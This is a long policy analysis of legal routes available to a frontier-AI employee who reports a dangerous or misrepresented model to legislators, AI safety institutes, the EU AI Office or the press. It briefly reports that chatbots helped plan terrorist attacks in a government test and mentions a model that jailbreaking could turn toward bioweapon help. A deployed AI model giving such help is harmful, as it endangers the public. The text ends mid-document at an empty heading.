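Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They call the phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to take years to settle its meaning. In the meantime, they argue, an employee would have to prove both a danger and a poor response, and an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

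The first part of this criticism is somewhat overstated. The bill also protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be such a failure. The engineer would only have to prove that a reasonable person in her position could have thought the response was inadequate. In version A, the company knows that the model can help someone kill many people and plans to release it anyway. The provision would protect almost nobody if that weren't enough for a reasonable belief.

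The phrase also has some merit, because requiring a poor response limits protection to cases where something has gone wrong. Frontier companies run tests to find dangers, and a careful company might find one every week and fix it.

The phrase could leave out the most responsible employees. Suppose the engineer gets her result in the morning, tells her manager in the afternoon and loses her job the next day. When she made the report, the company hadn't yet had a chance to respond, so it hadn't failed to do so. An employee who waited for executives to make a bad decision would have a stronger claim than one who warned them at once. Deleting the phrase would solve this, with the small drawback of protecting some reports about dangers the company was already handling well.

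### Taking a retaliation claim to the Labor Department

An employee whose employer punished her would complain to the secretary of labor and could go to federal court if the secretary took too long to decide, as under section 806. She would have to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report.

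That burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns played no part. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the law should presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of their report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

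Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. For that complaint, the bill adopts the procedure of the airline whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. The Legal 500 describes the bill as allowing six years to file a claim, but in the bill's text that limit applies to lawsuits. Unless Congress clarifies the point, the safer assumption for a dismissed employee is that she has 90 days to complain.

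An employee who won would get section 806's remedies, but with double back pay, and no contract could take these rights away. The bill has no fine for the company or reward for the whistleblower, and it doesn't mention shares. For senior AI staff, unvested equity may be worth far more than salary, and Gitau and colleagues say the courts haven't settled whether employees can recover it.

The Labor Department would rule on the firing, but it couldn't order another test of the model or postpone its launch. In deciding the case, it might have to ask whether the company's response to a danger was reasonable, which is an unusual question for labour investigators. The department has also read whistleblower laws narrowly before. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained in 2010 that it had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many of them because the employee worked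 for a listed company's private subsidiary.

### What the bill would change for the engineer

The table compares her position with those of colleagues in different circumstances. It assumes that each person's belief is reasonable and that any California employee who reports a danger is a covered employee unless otherwise noted.

| The report | Protected now? | Protected under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
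| Version A, from the engineer in California to any federal agency | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, if it is a regulatory or law enforcement agency |
| Version A, from an employee in a state that protects only reports of violations | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition |
| Version A, from a contractor in California | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition |
| A dangerous result, told to a manager before the company has responded | Yes, under SB 53 | Doubtful |
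| Version B, to the SEC, if the false statement deceived investors | Yes, under Dodd-Frank | Yes |
| A missed California reporting deadline, to a federal agency | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Probably not |

The bill would most help employees outside California and contractors everywhere. It would still not cover outside evaluators whom the AI company doesn't pay. A researcher at a testing organisation may work for months on an unreleased model without being the developer's employee or contractor. This gap will matter more if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their September promises to give outside evaluators embedded access.

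Trade secrets would remain a problem in version A. The bill labels a poor response to a danger an "AI violation", but it doesn't make that response illegal. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law, so it probably wouldn't apply. The engineer could win a claim over her dismissal and still face a lawsuit over the files she handed to an agency. Gitau and colleagues also want a ban on contracts that discourage reports, modelled on Rule 21F-17, because many employees will never learn that a court would refuse to enforce the agreement they signed.

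The bill would not give any agency authority over AI safety. If the engineer took version A to the FTC after the bill passed, the FTC would still have the same uncertain argument about unfair practices. The bill could make action more likely by prompting reports from employees who are now too afraid to make them, since Commerce can't consider restricting a model it doesn't know about. But Congress would have to pass a different law to give anyone clear power over the release.

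### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he couldn't schedule a vote on the bill. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, wrote to the labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill didn't pass, and The Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it isn't clear whether Grassley's was one of them or, if it was, who objected.

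The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A new version would have a reasonable chance of passing. The bill has had sponsors from both parties from the start. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44, so they would need only a few Republicans to reach 60 votes.

Congress could also make the engineer's position worse. A draft AI safety bill that Anthropic circulated in October would override some state laws, including SB 53, although the company has since said it will revise that part. The FRONTIER Act would also replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, Saxena reports. If Congress overrode SB 53's whistleblower section along with its safety rules, without passing a bill like Grassley's at the same time, the engineer could lose her current protection for taking version A to a federal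 agency.

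## Reporting to members of Congress and other legislators

A congressional committee can investigate any subject on which Congress could pass a law. It doesn't need a misled investor, as the SEC does, or a deceived customer. An engineer can therefore report a dangerous model to a committee even if the model breaks no rule. However, some laws that would protect her if she reported to an agency don't clearly protect her if she makes the same report to a legislator.

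### Which laws name legislators

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley includes members and committees of Congress among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee of a publicly traded AI company can report investor fraud to a senator instead of the SEC. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would include them too. New York's section 740 is the broadest, since its "public bodies" include Congress, state legislatures and elected local councils, along with their members and staff.

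Dodd-Frank offers nothing to someone who tells only Congress, just as it offered nothing to Paul Somers, who told only his managers.

California's section 1102.5 falls in between. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it protects an employee who reports a violation to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". A congressional committee that has opened an investigation should fit that description, but a single representative who isn't investigating anything may not. A court might also doubt that the representative's office is a "government agency". In version B, the engineer would therefore be safer reporting to a committee already investigating her company than to her own representative.

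### Is a member of Congress a "federal authority"?

In version A, she would have to rely on SB 53, which protects reports to "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term. The Institute thinks the phrase is broad but may not cover members of Congress, and Luskin also finds it unclear whether it does.

There is a decent argument for including members of Congress. SB 53 uses "authority" where section 1102.5 uses "agency", and it would be odd for a law meant to bring warnings to the government to exclude the people who write federal AI law. But an "authority" is usually a body that can give orders or enforce rules, and a single member of Congress can do neither. The California Legislature also described section 1102.5's clause on public bodies in its summary of SB 53 but left that clause out of SB 53's own list, and an employer would argue that the omission was deliberate.

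A committee has a stronger claim than an individual member because it can compel people to testify. But until a court adopts this reading, a whistleblower who relies on it risks losing their job.

The engineer could first send the same warning to California's attorney general, a report that SB 53 almost certainly protects. But if the company fired her over the call to Congress, it would argue that her report to the attorney general played no part. That argument would be strong if the company didn't know about the report.

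As a fallback, Luskin mentions the rule against firing employees in violation of public policy. She believes it gives AI employees in California significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. A judge might well apply it to someone fired for warning Congress about a biological weapon, but its results are hard to predict.

### From a private call to a subpoena

An employee can speak to Congress privately, telling only one aide, or publicly on live television. The table applies to an employee who works in California and reasonably believes what she reports.

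| Form of contact | Protection from retaliation | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Private approach to one member's office | Section 806 for fraud at a listed company; doubtful under California law | Only what the office promises |
| Briefing of committee staff | Section 806 as above; section 1102.5 for a violation, if the committee has an open inquiry; perhaps SB 53 for a danger | Only what the staff promise |
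| Voluntary testimony | The same as for a staff briefing | None at a public hearing; some in closed session |
| Testimony under subpoena | The same, plus a strong answer to any claim that she broke a contract | The same as for voluntary testimony |

No general law requires members of Congress or their aides to keep a private-sector whistleblower's name secret, and the Constitution shields a member from being sued for reading a confidential document aloud at a hearing. Offices that work with whistleblowers have good reason to be discreet, because they would otherwise lose their sources, but an employee can't force them to be. A sensible precaution is to have a lawyer make the first call and describe the problem without naming the employee or the company.

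Section 806 protects an employee who causes information to reach a member or committee. It doesn't mention congressional staff. A conversation with an aide should still be covered, but an employee can avoid the question by addressing a letter to the member.

Testifying in public also carries a risk, because the federal immunity for trade secrets covers what someone tells an official "in confidence" about a suspected violation. In version B, a private briefing should qualify if a court accepts that legislators and their staff are officials, but reading out the test result in front of cameras would not. A closed session is safer, and House rules require a committee to authorise the release of closed-session testimony.

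A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Refusing one can be a crime, and a confidentiality agreement is not a good excuse. Committees therefore sometimes issue a "friendly" subpoena to a willing witness, who can then tell her employer that she had no choice. But the subpoena doesn't create a new right against dismissal or protect the private conversations that led up to it.

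### Frances Haugen's two recipients

Frances Haugen, the best-known technology whistleblower to go to Congress, also reported to the SEC. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. With lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, she filed SEC complaints alleging that Facebook had misled investors about harms its own researchers had found, including Instagram's effects on some teenage girls. Her lawyers gave redacted documents to Congress, and she gave material to the Wall Street Journal. She testified before a Senate consumer protection subcommittee on 5 October 2021. Facebook said she had mischaracterised its research.

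Frances Haugen's complaints to the SEC brought her under Dodd-Frank's whistleblower protections, which her Senate testimony alone would not have done. The senators could ask about harm to teenagers whether or not it mattered to shareholders. At a hearing a few days before she testified, they also got Facebook's head of safety to promise that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for going to the Senate.

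New laws have taken much longer. Five years later, Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reported that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had repeatedly stalled.

### The September 2024 testimony

The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law held a similar hearing on AI in September 2024. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, said there had been long periods when employees could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. According to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, he also thought it plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities) within three years. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the senators that leading companies treated building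 it as a serious goal. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified.

Saunders' claim about stolen models was useful to a committee because staff could have checked it against OpenAI's security records. He asked for testing before and after deployment, shared results, and protection for whistleblowers. Congress has not made any of these a general duty for AI companies, although Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill eight months after Saunders' request.

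The witnesses had all left the companies they were describing. They aren't representative of everyone who talks to Congress, because current employees are more likely to do so privately. Senator Chuck Grassley said in remarks published by his office that AI whistleblowers had come to him to say "that things aren't right". He also said that nondisclosure agreements keep others away. He didn't say how many had come or what he had done with their information.

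### What legislators can do with a report

Any member of Congress can write to a company. On 29 October 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, many of them about Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers it had fired. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had found disappearing messages switched on in the three researchers' chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

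In the same letter, Casar complained about an earlier reply from OpenAI. He had asked about the Hugging Face breach in August, and the company's answer didn't mention the staff warnings that the New York Times reported in September. If an insider had told his office about the warnings directly, he might have asked for them in his first set of questions.

A letter from individual members has no legal force. A committee or subcommittee chair has far more power, because a committee can back its questions with a subpoena. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach and told it to produce records by 1 October. He also wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its public account, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

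Lying also carries more legal risk in a committee's inquiry, because the federal law against false statements covers congressional investigations conducted under a committee's authority, but probably not replies to a few members acting on their own.

Legislators can also pass information to prosecutors and regulators. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* warns companies that congressional investigations sometimes lead to criminal and regulatory cases. But a committee can't make the SEC or the Justice Department act on a file it sends them. If a company defies a subpoena, the committee must likewise persuade prosecutors to bring a case or ask a court to step in.

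No committee can order a company to keep a model off the market. Casar's group could only ask OpenAI to maintain its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. Congress could forbid a release only by passing a statute, which won't happen in the weeks before a launch.

City and state legislators have weaker versions of the same powers. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council heard former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and questioned representatives of four AI companies under oath. SpaceXAI, which the council had also subpoenaed, did not attend, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that when council members asked about the fired researchers, OpenAI's representative said she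 had not been involved in the decision to fire them. The council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

### The new majorities in January 2027

Democrats will take over the committee chairs, and with them control of subpoenas, when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. They lacked that power in August, when Casar and 18 colleagues could only urge the Republican Speaker to schedule hearings with AI chief executives, according to Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*.

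Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has the most definite plans. She has promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. She also wants a law to stop companies from releasing models until they prove that their safeguards prevent the models from helping with terrorist attacks, according to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). That law would apply directly to version A.

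Lau and colleagues report that other Democrats intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to assess AI failures quickly and brief Congress on them. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, but its members count as members of Congress under section 806.

AI safety will have to compete for attention in the next Congress. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a running list of promised inquiries, lists a burst of demands in late November about Nvidia, its chief executive and chip exports to China. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, but Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chairman, said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

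### Party politics and expertise

An election can suddenly change how useful it is to report to a legislator. Grassley has done more than any other senator for AI whistleblowers, and he loses the Judiciary chair in January. A member may also want a report mainly to attack the president or a disliked executive, and the employee can't control how the member uses it.

But AI safety is less partisan than most subjects. On the day Hawley announced his investigation, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen separately pressed OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Cruz says he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. An employee can lower the political risk further by briefing staff from both parties on the same committee, though more people will know who she is.

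Committee staff can find people who understand a test result, but it takes time. Hassan had the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, test whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. All four did, each in under 12 hours. The GAO said the details weren't new, but that AI had cut weeks or months of planning to hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

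The GAO study shows that Congress can get competent technical work done without any regulatory power over AI. But the study ran from December 2025 to October 2026 and tested publicly available products. A company could release several new models in that time, and the GAO would not have known about a bad result on an unreleased model unless somebody told it.

Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Representative Maxwell Frost said at a House roundtable in April 2026 that he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place. His pessimism about legislation is reasonable, but it matters less for an employee whose immediate aim is to have someone with subpoena power ask her company the right question.

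### What the engineer should do

In version A, Congress would probably be interested, but the engineer's protection is uncertain and time is short. A senator could help most before the launch by calling the company's chief executive or pressing the Commerce Department to consider export controls. The engineer should start with California's attorney general and Commerce, since SB 53 protects her if she goes to Commerce herself. Her lawyer could then approach Hassan's staff without naming her. Even if the model comes out on schedule, her account would give the committee a concrete example of a dangerous release that current law allows.

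In version B, she should file with the SEC first, as Haugen did, if the false statement could have misled investors. She can then brief a committee that has an open inquiry into her company, which should bring her under section 1102.5. She can also suggest that the committee ask executives what the test found. They would have to disclose the result, refuse to answer, or repeat the false claim to the committee and risk prosecution.

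## Reporting to an AI safety institute or the EU AI Office

Congress's auditors could only test chatbots that were already on sale, but a few government bodies can get access to models earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test frontier models with the developers' consent, and the European Union's AI Office enforces EU rules on frontier model developers. All three have staff who could understand the engineer's test result with little explanation, but their legal positions differ greatly.

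| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it receive an insider's report? | Yes, though it appears to have no special channel | Yes, but it was not on the official list of recipients in November 2025 | Yes, through an anonymous channel |
| Does local law protect the reporter? | Probably in California, less clearly elsewhere | Only if she meets extra conditions | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
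| Can it investigate the company? | Only if the company cooperates | Only if the company cooperates | Yes, it can demand documents and access to the model |
| Can it compel a change? | No | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and isn't a regulator. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI. It can't subpoena documents, fine companies or delay releases.

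The institute sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. Such cooperation can improve a product. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI had good reason to want those flaws fixed, whereas the company in version A has already decided to go ahead.

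A tip could still be valuable. If CAISI has access to the model, its scientists can repeat the engineer's test and report the result as their own, perhaps without the company learning about the tip. Other officials would then have a finding from government scientists instead of one employee's claim. CAISI is also in the same department as the export control officials, who might be able to delay the launch.

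SB 53's protection for the report depends on whether CAISI counts as "a federal authority". An employer could argue that it doesn't, because a standards body has no authority over anybody. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. If the phrase covered only bodies with that jurisdiction, it would cover nobody. Courts try not to read a law in a way that makes its words useless, so CAISI should count. The engineer can remove most of the doubt by addressing her report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, and sending CAISI a copy.

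Version B is easier under California law. Section 1102.5 protects reporting a violation to any government agency, and CAISI is part of one. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets should also apply if she speaks in confidence. If the company gave CAISI the same false account of the test, CAISI could pass her evidence to the Justice Department.

Section 806 is less reliable, even for a report of investor fraud at a listed company. It requires the agency receiving the report to be a federal "regulatory or law enforcement agency", and CAISI is neither, although the Commerce Department, which houses it, regulates exports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the same problem. Congress should name CAISI in the bill, since it would be strange for a law about AI whistleblowers to leave out the federal office that tests AI models.

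### The UK's prescribed persons

Suppose the engineer works in her company's London office instead. In version A, the content of her report is less likely to disqualify her from protection than under most American laws. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers, including many contractors, who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. She must reasonably believe that the release is likely to endanger people, however few, and that her report is in the public interest.

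Choosing a recipient is harder. The usual route outside the company is to report to a "prescribed person", a recipient that ministers have officially listed along with the subjects it covers. The worker must reasonably believe that her concern falls within those subjects and that her information is substantially true.

The UK government's *Whistleblowing* guidance of 26 November 2025 did not include AISI in its list of prescribed persons. The schedule behind that list, in the UK government's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*, also left out the science secretary, whose department runs AISI. Ministers have since changed the schedule, adding the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms, on 2 June 2026 (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026). They may have added AISI too, so an AI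 worker should check the current list before contacting AISI.

AISI's absence fits the list's usual pattern. Ministers usually choose bodies that oversee a sector, often as its regulator, according to the UK government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, whereas the AI Security Institute describes itself as a "research organisation". But the list also includes a children's charity, the NSPCC, and every member of the House of Commons. Ministers can add a body by order, without an Act of Parliament. They signed the latest amending order on 28 April 2026, and it took effect five weeks later, according to the UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026*.

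If AISI is still not on the list, the engineer can report to it and keep her protection only by meeting stricter conditions. The UK government's *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* describes several ways to do so:

- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing;
- no prescribed person covers the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer would destroy or conceal the evidence;
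- the failure is "exceptionally serious", which the legislation doesn't define.

She also can't be acting for personal gain, and making the report must be reasonable in the circumstances. In version A she could meet the first condition by describing the danger to her manager in writing. Choosing AISI would then be easy to defend as reasonable, because it is a government body that already handles sensitive information about AI models. A tribunal would probably agree, but it would rule only after she had lost her job.

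Reporting to a recipient already on the list is safer. The health secretary's entry covers protecting the public in England from "disease or other dangers to health", and workers can report these concerns directly to the UK Health Security Agency. A model that helps someone spread a pathogen fits that description well, and the agency has scientists who understand the biology. A worker could ask the agency to bring in AISI to test the model.

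The entries about health and safety at work are a worse fit. They cover dangers to the public from work activities, but local councils usually enforce safety law in offices, so an engineer who followed the entries literally might have to report a biological weapons test to her local council.

In version B, she could report the false statement to the business secretary, whose entry in the list covers "fraud, and other misconduct, in relation to companies". She could also tell a member of Parliament, since MPs can receive reports on any subject listed.

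None of this gives AISI power over the release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, concluded in July 2026 that AISI had world-class technical capacity but relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no link to regulatory action. The group wants a dedicated regulator that could demand access to models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

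### Could complaints cost an institute its access?

The main reason to report to an institute is its expertise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A consumer protection lawyer who received the engineer's report would first need to find someone with that knowledge.

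Insiders also have information that government testers need. An institute with a few weeks' access to a model can try only some of the ways to misuse it, and an engineer at the company can tell the institute which one worked.

The argument against CAISI and AISI accepting whistleblower reports is that they depend on companies' goodwill. A company that is happy for government scientists to test its models might be unhappy if they also took complaints from its staff. It could delay handing over models, allow fewer employees to speak to the institute, or end the arrangement. Accepting a report about one model might therefore reduce what the institute learns about every future model.

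British ministers value this access. Kanishka Narayan, a UK minister, called the country's ability to see frontier models before release "really, really unique" and said only the US shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Ministers who value the access may hesitate to give AISI a job that annoys the companies.

There is no good evidence on how companies would react, because neither institute appears to have run an open channel for complaints. But companies already accept that an institute might find something alarming and tell ministers, and an insider's warning only makes that more likely. Companies would also have a reason to keep cooperating, since one that stopped soon after a safety complaint would look as if it had something to hide.

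The worry is more convincing for some reports than for others. If AISI investigated which executive lied or why a researcher lost her job, companies would have good reason to treat its scientists as investigators. That is a reason to send version B's allegation of dishonesty to an enforcement agency. But the worry is a much weaker reason for AISI to ignore the technical warning in version A, which its scientists could check as part of their ordinary testing.

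Close cooperation also creates a risk for the whistleblower. The engineer may already know the institute's testers, and one pointed question from them could reveal her as the source. She can reduce this risk by asking them to include her test among several others. If her job already involves working with the institute, she may be able to suggest the test openly, but she should first check what the company allows her to share. Companies can dismiss employees over their rules on sensitive information, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers.

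### The EU AI Office's channel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It can question companies without their permission, so it risks less by accepting complaints. On 24 November 2025 it opened a reporting channel for people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. Employees, contractors and suppliers can use it, including those outside the EU.

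A whistleblower can send a report and supporting documents anonymously in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, she can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving her name. Being able to answer questions matters for a technical warning, because an expert will first want to know how she ran the test.

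According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff members receive all reports to the AI Office and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback on the outcome within three months, or six at most. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives the first deadline as seven working days. AIWI advised the Commission on the channel, so it is not neutral, but it concedes that it can't verify the confidentiality protections in practice.

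Someone with no professional connection to the company would have to use a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous. Users must give their identity and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. An employee in a hurry could easily use this tool by mistake.

The Commission's page about the whistleblower channel doesn't give the number of reports received or describe any action that resulted from one. This is only weak evidence that the channel has failed, since cases in a good confidential channel wouldn't be publicized, but it leaves employees with no track record to judge the channel by.

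### Protection from August 2026

When the channel opened, it offered confidentiality but no clear protection from retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to these reports. The directive explicitly covers them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

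The EU amended the AI Act shortly before that date. The main delays were to duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not to whistleblower protection. The date therefore appears unchanged, but an employee should ask a lawyer to confirm this in the amended text before relying on it. If the date did move, she could fall back on AIWI's argument that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the directive already covered product safety.

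*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects contractors, shareholders and former staff who report, as well as employees. It lets them report to an outside authority without reporting internally first, and it treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national one. People who report anonymously are still protected if the company later identifies them.

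It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 doesn't, which the Institute for Law & AI regrets because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

The directive requires the employee to have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it isn't strictly unlawful. A breach that hasn't happened yet can also qualify if it is very likely, so a planned release can be enough. The directive also protects the employee from liability for revealing trade secrets if she needed to reveal them to expose the breach.

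### What the AI Office can do to a company

On 2 August 2026 the Commission also gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises that power for it. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw the model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

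These powers make version A a different case in Europe. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A company that offered the engineer's model in the EU, knowing that a little jailbreaking would make it help with a biological weapon, would probably violate the duty to assess and reduce risk. The company could argue that its safeguards were adequate, but the AI Office could test them.

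In version B, the false public statement may not itself break the AI Act. But the AI Office would know from the engineer's report what to ask for in a formal demand, and if the company repeated the claim in its answer, it could be fined for supplying misleading information.

Reporting to the AI Office has two practical limits. A company can release a model in the US first and keep it out of Europe while it argues with the office, and a pathogen released in America would spread to other countries. The office is also unproven. It had its new powers for only a few months of 2026, and AIWI wrote when the channel opened that the office had yet to show it could enforce the rules. An employee whose company plans to launch a model in two weeks can't count on the office to act in time.

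### Using the EU channel from California

The engineer can use the EU channel from California to talk anonymously with specialists whose office has power over the company. American regulators also accept tips from abroad. AIWI notes that people outside the US received about 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021.

But she would lose almost all her legal protection. The directive covers people whose working relationship falls under EU law, and hers doesn't. The AI Office isn't on SB 53's list of recipients, and section 1102.5 doesn't cover a breach of the AI Act alone. In version B she would have a violation of California law to report, but a court might still decide that a European office is not a "government agency" under section 1102.5.

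The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover reports to foreign officials, so her employer could sue her for sending the test files to Brussels, even if she had evidence of a violation. Sending technical details of a dangerous model abroad might also break US export controls, so she should see a lawyer before she uploads anything.

One insider told AIWI that a dedicated channel would be valuable if staff felt certain that using it was "both authorized and appropriate". The EU channel is often appropriate for Californians, but American law doesn't clearly authorise them to use it.

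In version A, she should report to California's attorney general and the Commerce Department before turning to the EU. If the company plans to offer the model in Europe, her lawyer could then consider a short anonymous warning to the AI Office that describes the danger without including files or instructions for misuse. A colleague in the company's Dublin office who had seen the same result would be in a much better position to send the full account, because EU law would protect that colleague.

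In version B, any report to the SEC should also come first. According to AIWI, whistleblowers don't automatically lose the SEC's protection by reporting to the AI Office, but that report doesn't replace one to the SEC.

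## Going to the press or the public

If the engineer has warned her managers, the attorney general and the Commerce Department, and the company still plans to release the model, she may consider calling a journalist. A newspaper can reach customers, investors and legislators at once, and companies sometimes reverse a decision within days of bad publicity. But a newspaper can't subpoena a company or order it to delay a launch, and US whistleblower law rarely protects private-sector employees who talk to the press, even if everything they say is true.

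### The Boeing auditors

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann joined Boeing as auditors in January 2007. Their group tested the computer controls behind the company's financial reporting. Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies to assess such controls every year. Both men thought managers were pressing auditors to rate the controls as effective. They also objected that outside contractors were helping to design controls as well as audit them. They complained repeatedly to management from February.

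In April a reporter from the Seattle Post-Intelligencer left messages for Neumann and Tides. Neither replied at first, because they hoped to resolve the matter inside Boeing. Neumann talked in late May, when the reporter came to his home. Tides forwarded internal emails and documents in July, after a performance review he considered unfair. Boeing monitored both men's work computers and email accounts, found the messages, and fired them that autumn for giving company information to the media without permission.

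The auditors sued under section 806, which also protects an employee who causes information to reach one of its listed recipients. They argued that a newspaper story could count, because Congress or a regulator may read it. Silverman (2011), in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, rejected this argument for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court that covers California. The auditors' reading would protect telling almost anyone, which would make the list of recipients meaningless. Congress had wanted to protect reports to people with the "capacity or authority to act effectively" on them.

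The Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2011, according to Arnold's *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*. Another clause of section 806 protects employees who assist in legal proceedings over fraud, and the National Whistleblower Center had suggested that it might cover some disclosures to the media. The panel didn't decide that point because the auditors hadn't raised it, so the argument remains open, but employees who relied on it would be risking their jobs.

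The auditors had complained to managers who were on the list of recipients, but those complaints didn't protect them, because Boeing fired them over the leak. Similarly, if the engineer reports to the attorney general in March and calls a newspaper in April, the call may give her employer a lawful reason to dismiss her.

The panel's reasoning fits frontier AI badly. Congress could assume that the SEC was able to act on fraud, but in version A no listed recipient has clear authority over the release, so a newspaper might be as likely as any of them to stop it. That is a good reason to change the statute, but judges are unlikely to add newspapers to the list themselves.

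### The air marshal

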